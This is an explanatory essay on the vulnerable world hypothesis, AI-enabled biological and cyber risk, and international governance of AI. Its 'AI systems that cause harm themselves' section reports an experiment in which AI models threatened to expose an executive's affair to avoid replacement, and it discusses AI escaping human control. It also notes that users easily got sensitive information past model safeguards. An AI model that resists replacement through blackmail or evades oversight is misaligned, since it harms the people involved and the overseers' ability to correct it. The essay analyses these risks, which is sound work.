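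*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but how rare that desire must be to prevent one depends on how many people are able to cause it. Suppose one person acting alone could release a pathogen that would cause a global catastrophe, and each person with that ability has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year.

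| People with the ability | Chance that someone uses it within a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% |

Making people kinder would reduce the risk only modestly. If ten million people had the ability and each became half as likely to use it, the yearly risk would still be over 99 per cent. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the total risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology would be, and halving the residual matters only within a narrow range of destructiveness.

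In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines were easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived, and mutual fear might have been enough to start a war, even without madmen. The real situation may have been closer to this than most people thought. Bostrom cites a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were.

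In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving and heating warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. No single actor can cause or prevent the disaster.

In the remaining case, a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. The Americans expected their 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatonnes, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. A world state would help little against this kind of danger, because Bostrom defines the danger as one in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead.

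### Policing people and governing states

Herz and Deudney worried mainly about what states can do to one another. Deudney mentions terrorists too, but his proposed union mostly restrains governments. Bostrom also worries about what he calls a lack of governance "at the bottom". Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and this failure would matter much more if one murderer could kill a million people.

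With easy nukes, Hobbes's point that the weakest person can kill the strongest would apply to states as well. One person could badly hurt a state, and the state might not know whom to threaten in return. Deterrence, the main reason for thinking that nuclear states can live with anarchy, would not stop someone who didn't mind dying.

A global monopoly on legitimate violence alone wouldn't solve this problem, since existing states have one at home and people still commit murder there. To stop a Type-1 technology, a world state would also have to know what people were doing in their kitchens. The National Interest's *The Next Lenin* had already argued that only an oppressive police state could fully control new tools of mass destruction.

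Bostrom illustrates such policing with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they come in. If the AI flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can send the police or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

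The system's errors may be a bigger problem than its cost. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If the system flagged one innocent person in a thousand as a plotter, it would flag about 8 million, or a thousand for every real plotter. If it also missed one plotter in a thousand, eight would get through. Civilization could survive if each of them destroyed a city, but perhaps not if each released a pathogen that kills billions.

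Surveillance does little to prevent a safe first strike, because the dangerous actors are the governments running the surveillance. Bostrom thinks more domestic control might even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. An authority that could inspect all states and make them give up the weapon would help. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. Bostrom says that if one country's carelessness could let a terrorist make a pathogen that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse to monitor its citizens, even if its constitution protects their privacy.

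He also argues that governments can't safely wait until they see the danger. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system takes years to build, so governments would have to build it beforehand and keep it on standby. Bostrom acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that someone might use the system to impose totalitarian rule.

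### Pathogens

AI could become a Type-1 danger by giving ordinary people the abilities of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this in a biology laboratory, conducted in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading chatbots without the usual safety filters.

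Five people in the internet group and four in the chatbot group finished the core tasks, but the chatbot users got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to success being 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

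AI made a much larger difference when novices worked only on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

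Laboratory work takes practice that a chatbot can't supply, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explains only part of the difference. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations for one laboratory task. Only 29 of the 77 people with chatbots reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The others often fell short of that step because the chatbot had given them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

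Trained scientists with laboratories may be a greater worry than beginners because they need less help to become dangerous, though there are far fewer of them. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no legal safeguards backed its decision.

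AI can also help defend against pathogens. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) describes AI as changing both everyday public health work and outbreak detection. But better vaccine designs may not save much time in an emergency. Moderna settled on its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no country authorized a fully tested vaccine until December. Testing and production took up most of that time. An attacker doesn't need to run clinical trials, so AI may help attackers sooner than defenders unless governments prepare with better ventilation, protective equipment and stockpiles. These measures would protect people without putting them under surveillance.

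### Cyberattacks

Hackers already show that plenty of people will cause damage for money, politics or curiosity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It said AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The following month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

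Defenders gain more in software security than in biology. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. A software company can run such a system on its own code before attackers see it, and can copy the repair to every user at almost no cost. The weak point is installation, because many hospitals and power companies run old software and are slow to update it.

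AI increases the damage that small groups can do by hacking, but it also improves defences against it. A devastating attack in Bostrom's sense would have to halve world output for a decade. The most expensive cyberattack so far, NotPetya in 2017, cost around $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of world output that year. An attack on power or water systems could be much worse, but hacking alone seems less likely than a pathogen to be a black ball.

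### States that strike or race first

AI could also give governments a reason to attack. Bostrom says that progress in sensors, data processing, AI and drones is already threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. Each side might see its own ability to find the other's missiles as defensive, but under mutual assured destruction both are safer if neither has that ability.

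The attacker would need to find almost all of its rival's weapons. If a country had ten submarines at sea and its rival had a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the rival would have only about a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten. One missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities, so a safe first strike against a large arsenal still looks a long way off. But a frightened government might overestimate its rival's abilities and keep its own missiles on higher alert.

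Bostrom describes the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as another possible Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless, so a disaster could happen even if no developer wanted one. Treaties might change these incentives, as might one developer getting far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

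This kind of danger fits the older argument for authority over states quite well, except that the leading developers are mostly companies. A government can regulate a company in its own territory but may not want to if it fears a rival government won't do the same.

### AI systems that cause harm themselves

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers put 16 AI models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs of one version of the experiment. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The result shows that a model can choose to harm someone without a user asking it to, but is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

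*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to escape human control if something triggered it. It argues that economic and strategic pressure to use such systems makes avoiding this situation implausible. It therefore recommends several layers of safeguards to keep the system from escaping control for as long as it is in use.

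Such a system could fit more than one type in Bostrom's scheme. If competition pushes companies into releasing it too early, the problem is incentives, and an authority above the competitors could help. If everyone cooperates, takes reasonable care and still misjudges the system, the problem is a hidden flaw, and a world authority could make the same mistake. In either case, watching people wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous actor would be a computer program.

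Violence interdependence also describes this case poorly, since it concerns what people and states can do to one another. AI could strengthen the defence by monitoring other AI systems, but only if the monitors are reliable. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, note that safeguards in biology are similarly hard to set up without knowing how some AI systems will act. Unreliability also affects Bostrom's own remedy. The High-tech Panopticon would give an AI a live view of nearly everyone on Earth and let it direct the police's attention, which would be terrible if the AI were unreliable.

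### What "unless" leaves open

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. Someone could accept this without supporting a world surveillance state, and try instead to stop a few dangerous lines of research. Bostrom says the danger is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but that other reasons could outweigh it, though he says almost nothing about what those might be. People often read the paper as a recommendation for a world surveillance state, and Bostrom partly invited this by writing in his summary for policymakers that a general ability to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance.

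Bostrom's global governance need not be a world state. It could consist of strong international institutions or, consistent with his hypothesis, one superpower that could impose its will in an emergency. But if no state may refuse to comply, someone has to be able to compel a nuclear power, which leads back to Craig's argument for a monopoly of force.

Bostrom also does not predict that any of this will happen. He points out that the world spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and, after decades of trying, has made only limited progress in getting rid of them. The agreement that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals is a more hopeful example, though it required much less of governments than disarmament would.

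### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes. He says that people keep warning about small groups doing more damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

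The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports Hanson's view. The cult had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill on a huge scale, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin seem to have killed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. But past trends are weak evidence about a new kind of technology. For example, nobody could have predicted the power of the Hiroshima bomb by extrapolating from the most destructive bombs up to 1944.

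Hanson also objects that extreme cases are a bad guide to policy. For every unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone can imagine another that it might cause, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. This objection is fair, because Bostrom's paper discusses the benefits of surveillance at length and its dangers only briefly.

No experiment could settle whether Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true because, as Nielsen explains, it concerns all possible future technologies, combined with whatever defences exist at the time. Its rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that inventions that make destruction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely. Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts simply assume this is true.

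### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that invention isn't a random draw. He proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom had called giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing a car in general also looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know how the parts fit together, though mechanics do it every day.

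Ćirković presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, but Bostrom had already partly anticipated it. He suggested that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and he wanted governments and scientists to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

A good map of the black balls would also help attackers by showing them where to search, and AI could do much of the searching. Nielsen observes that people seldom find dangerous weapons by chance, because finding them takes enough understanding to search in the right place. Whoever made the map would therefore have to keep parts of it secret, which is the problem Szilard faced in the thought experiment.

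### Governments as users of dangerous technology

Bostrom's remedies give governments more power over everyone else, but governments have built and used most of the world's most destructive weapons. A world government would want such weapons to prevent rebellion, and Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal. It might also suppress harmless inventions that threatened its power. Governments that can solve a problem may also be unwilling to. Many could tax pollution, for example, but subsidize fossil fuels instead.

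In a footnote, Bostrom mentions rulers who might kill much of their own population if an AI police force could put down any resistance and robots could replace the workers. He thinks they would have less reason to do so by then, because they could stay in power without the killing and would be rich enough to support everyone. This argument relies heavily on the rulers' good sense. Ćirković adds that repression can enlarge the apocalyptic residual. His example is the scientist Ye Wenjie in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

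Some critics would rather speed up technology, hoping that every danger has an antidote. Suppose people invent a dangerous technology ten years before its antidote, which then takes two years to distribute. If invention went twice as fast, the dangerous period would shrink from twelve years to seven. But the period would also start sooner, and seven years would be far too long for a pathogen that spreads around the world in months. The approach also fails if some danger has no antidote, as may be true of nuclear weapons.

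Nielsen looks for a form of surveillance that would detect catastrophic plots while protecting people's freedom at least as well as the law does now. He is surprised that companies such as Apple, which has more information about him than the East German secret police had about most citizens, seem to have done so little harm with it. Most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, which encourages him because it leaves obvious improvements to try. Bostrom discusses one such improvement, requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system.

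Such safeguards would also have to survive a change of government. During the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

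## International control of AI compared with control of the atom

The 1946 plan for atomic control failed because neither superpower would take the first risk. The international limits on AI that researchers and AI companies now propose may face the same problem. Craig would ask whether each great power could accept whoever enforces the rules, since Stalin saw the atomic authority as a cover for American rule. Deudney would ask whether states could restrain one another with nobody in command. If states are to stay sovereign, a proposal has to do well on at least one of these tests.

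### Chips and fissile material

AI's closest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chip, because companies train their leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips running together for months. In most other ways, AI is quite different from nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
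| What inspectors can look for | Radiation, reactors, enrichment plants | Large data centres and their power lines |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the file can copy a model |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine | Much of office work, software and research |
| Speed of change | Slow since the 1960s | New leading models every few months |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly companies |
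| What one hidden violation gives | A few bombs | A lead that may grow |

Very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine in ten of the most advanced chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 per cent.

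American officials once thought they had similar control over uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, helped the United States and Britain buy up most of the known high-grade ore, and guessed that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviets found ore in Central Asia and in occupied Germany, and tested a bomb in four years. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right, but Reuters had reported a year earlier that Chinese engineers had a prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of machine, though it hadn't yet made a working chip.

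American export controls may also weaken the bottleneck they rely on. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said they were ordering few while building up their own industry. If that industry succeeds, inspectors under a future treaty will have more factories to monitor.

AI chip smuggling is already a problem. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In three months, 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together could do about twenty times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening. Chinese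 companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the US Commerce Department acted to restrict in November.

Chips do have one advantage for inspectors, because they wear out or become outdated within several years, whereas a hidden stockpile of plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. An authority that controlled the factories would eventually control most of the useful chips, even if it missed many at the start.

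### Finding a hidden project

A data centre with 140,000 H100 chips needs about 200 megawatts, including cooling, which is as much as 160,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot one that large, but they can't easily tell a warehouse with a thousand chips from any other warehouse.

The atomic consultants of 1946 wanted to make inspection easier by banning national enrichment plants. A similar ban won't work for AI, because every country wants data centres for ordinary business. Inspectors would instead have to find out how the chips were being used, which is the kind of inspection the consultants had rejected.

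Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to verify rules on training large AI models in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would declare every large training run and hand over records of it, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the results matched the fingerprints. They could inspect a random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the 1,000 about 95 per cent of the time.

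This method fails if the owner has tampered with the chips or hidden them elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six fairly independent methods of verification, including monitoring devices attached to chips and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large AI projects. But nobody had yet built or seriously tested many of the tools.

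How good verification has to be depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. Suppose two countries with equally advanced AI agree to pause development, and one secretly resumes. The other notices after two months and resumes too. At the usual pace of research, the cheat is two months ahead, which is probably tolerable. But if AI systems do the research ten times as fast, the cheat has gained the equivalent of twenty months of progress at the usual pace.

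Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If this continues, a violation that governments could tolerate today may frighten them in a few years. They would then want the near certainty that the American Joint Chiefs demanded in 1946. This is a reason to agree on limits early, but a government that expects to win the race has the opposite incentive.

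### Copies and owners

A trained model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no inspector can get it back. Running many copies takes a lot of chips, so chip controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but a small group may not need many copies.

The best downloadable models are not far behind those of the leading companies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese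 models in general. If an agreement stopped only the leading companies, anyone might be able to download a model as good as theirs within a year.

Another difference from 1946 is that AI is mostly in private hands. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) reports that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index counted for 2022. This ought to make enforcement easier, because the police can close a data centre that breaks the law, while closing a foreign government's plutonium plant would take an army. However, the essay adds that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

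Aviation may be a closer precedent for AI than the bomb, since aircraft were useful to businesses as well as armies. *Silicon Sovereigns* draws on Waqar Zaidi's history of campaigns to put aviation and atomic energy under international bodies. In the 1930s and 1940s, many respectable people wanted an international air force. Governments kept their own air forces but accepted more modest international oversight of civil flying. Governments may well treat AI the same way, agreeing on common rules for civilian products but none for the most dangerous systems.

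### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of the institute's researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems until researchers knew how to continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risk of war as low and its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium.

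The institute published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so smaller groups pose little risk. A hidden group of 1,600 would need only 18 days.

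The limit would also weaken over time. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 240 times as many today. The draft would therefore ban some kinds of AI research too. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, and the atomic consultants had already worried about having to keep track of scientists.

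Under the draft, an international technical body would verify compliance. Each government would enforce the rules at home, and the coalition could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force against a country that built dangerous AI anyway. The coalition would need more force than any likely violator has, but not a monopoly on force, because the United States and China would both keep their armed forces.

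The draft does better on Craig's test than the 1946 plan did, because China would be one of the enforcers instead of submitting to an American one. Smaller countries might resent two powers policing everyone else, as many resent the privileges of the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of them accepted that treaty. Nobody could compel the United States or China to stop, however, if either broke the agreement.

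The other power could still resume its own development, which is the kind of mutual restraint Deudney wants. Monitored data centres that each side could switch back to training would roughly correspond to his fortified sites for rebuilding bombs. But both sides would have to accept the starting point. A halt at today's levels would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling above them would let Chinese companies catch up. The two governments could easily spend years on this question, much as the negotiators of 1946 argued over whether disarmament or inspection should come first.

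The draft acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The public may support it more than governments do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though people can think that without wanting foreign inspectors in American data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that great powers could deter each other from racing to superintelligence without a treaty. They thought a great power would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply,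 and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to race. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation fairly well.

In this arrangement, spies do the verifying and each state enforces its own demands. It needs no monopoly of force or common enforcer, so Craig's test hardly applies. The restraint is mutual as long as each side can attack the other's projects. But it depends on keeping the means of attack ready, a practice that Deudney thinks nuclear weapons made dangerous.

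The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name implies. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is obvious to everyone. Under the sabotage plan, a government would have to attack first, based on what its rival might be about to build. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments may misjudge how close a rival is. They could then strike a harmless project or wait too long.

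Barnett and Scher point out that under this plan a company's defences must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but weak enough for a foreign government to watch the project and damage it. They also note that rivals can see and reach today's projects because training takes so many chips, and that this could change. They rate the risk of war as high.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of how governments would behave. American officials considered attacking or sabotaging China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. They decided not to act, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Governments have been bolder against weaker countries. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have made, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran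 had replaced them within about a year.

Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a determined country than to stop it. If each successful attack set a project back three months, a rival would need forty attacks to delay it by ten years, and the victim would look for ways to retaliate throughout. The plan may still buy time to negotiate, and Barnett and Scher suggest studying how states could move from threats of sabotage to an agreement with verification.

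### Plans from the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators from groups such as METR would work inside companies with employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and verify that the companies kept their commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

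Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law that would set a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this purpose, while Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

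If only American companies observed a longer wait of 90 days, and it slowed them by its full length, they would lose between a quarter and a half of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei describes. They would probably lose less, since they could keep working with older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also criticizes Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, because this encourages others to race too.

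On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The limit would rise as companies met this condition, whereas Amodei would mainly limit the pace of development.

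For now the companies enforce most of this on themselves. In September six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms: press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Congress could make such rules binding without a new monopoly of force, since the federal government already has one at home, though it has none over companies in China.

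China gave one answer to Craig's question when its commerce ministry treated Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and also to deny it powerful chips and the machines for making them. He wants the chip controls because a lead gives American companies room to slow down, but a restraint that keeps one side permanently ahead is not mutual. Baruch's plan had the same weakness, because it asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the Americans kept their advantage.

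In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He later said he would support one only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). That is close to the halt Barnett and Scher want, but they would start building the means to verify it now.

### What should a limit measure?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, a figure that doesn't depend on the designers' skill. AI has no equally good unit of measurement. Computation is simple to count, but the count doesn't account for improvements in method.

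Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on AI development partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the cube root of their product is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed each word from four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure reflects improvements in method as well as in computation, and evaluators could calculate it on private text that no model had been trained on.

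In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training could make a model much better at hacking even if its predictions stopped improving.

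Disagreement over what to measure is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals. Nuclear arms agreements counted missiles and warheads because each side could understand and check the count. If two American companies can't agree on a measure for AI, a Chinese negotiator has good reason to suspect that any American measure favours American methods. A treaty that combined several measures, such as computation, perplexity and tests of dangerous skills, would be harder to game but would give the two sides more to disagree about.

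### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a regular dialogue on AI, which they agreed to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments announced the channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

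They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls minimum guardrails. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had tightened its chip controls again a few days before the Shenzhen meeting.

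Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training, register its chips or admit inspectors. Their promise to keep humans in charge of military AI requires little of either side, since generals don't usually want AI to start a war without their approval. The promise is also very hard to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, suggests this by noting that neither side has explained how it will work. An American inspector could count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but could hardly tell whether a Chinese officer had really considered an AI system's advice or had just pressed a button to approve it.

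## Advanced AI as a way to create a world state

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI, but a world government might form without their agreement. Some researchers think that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could become a world government, even if nobody had planned it. Herz, Deudney and Craig argue that the danger they describe makes an authority over it necessary. The argument about AI is instead that the technology might produce an authority, which could be true even if nobody needs one.

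### How an AI project could become a government

*AGI and World Government*, a note published in January 2026 by the research organization Forethought, sets out the argument step by step. Forethought published it as work in progress that it didn't plan to pursue. The note concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. It assumes that the builders can make AGI follow the values they choose, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

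Someone then has to choose the AI's values. The project would probably write a constitution for its AI, and its governing board would settle unclear cases and approve changes. The board would therefore control what the AI did and any later systems the project built.

AGI might also be so good at AI research that each system quickly designs a better one, a process called an intelligence explosion. The project could then reach superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. That might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

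The project could still share its AI or hand power to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. Unless other countries had restrained it in time, it would be a de facto world government.

According to Forethought, for an AI project to create a world state, its progress would have to be fast, continue long enough to produce enormous abilities, and depend little on anyone outside the project. The likelihood also depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless it shared its AI. They would find it harder to pressure a coalition that included the main chipmaking countries.

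Forethought says only that people should take this outcome seriously. It also considers the possibilities that rivals soon catch up, AI escapes human control, or governments cooperate.

### One decision-maker, two routes

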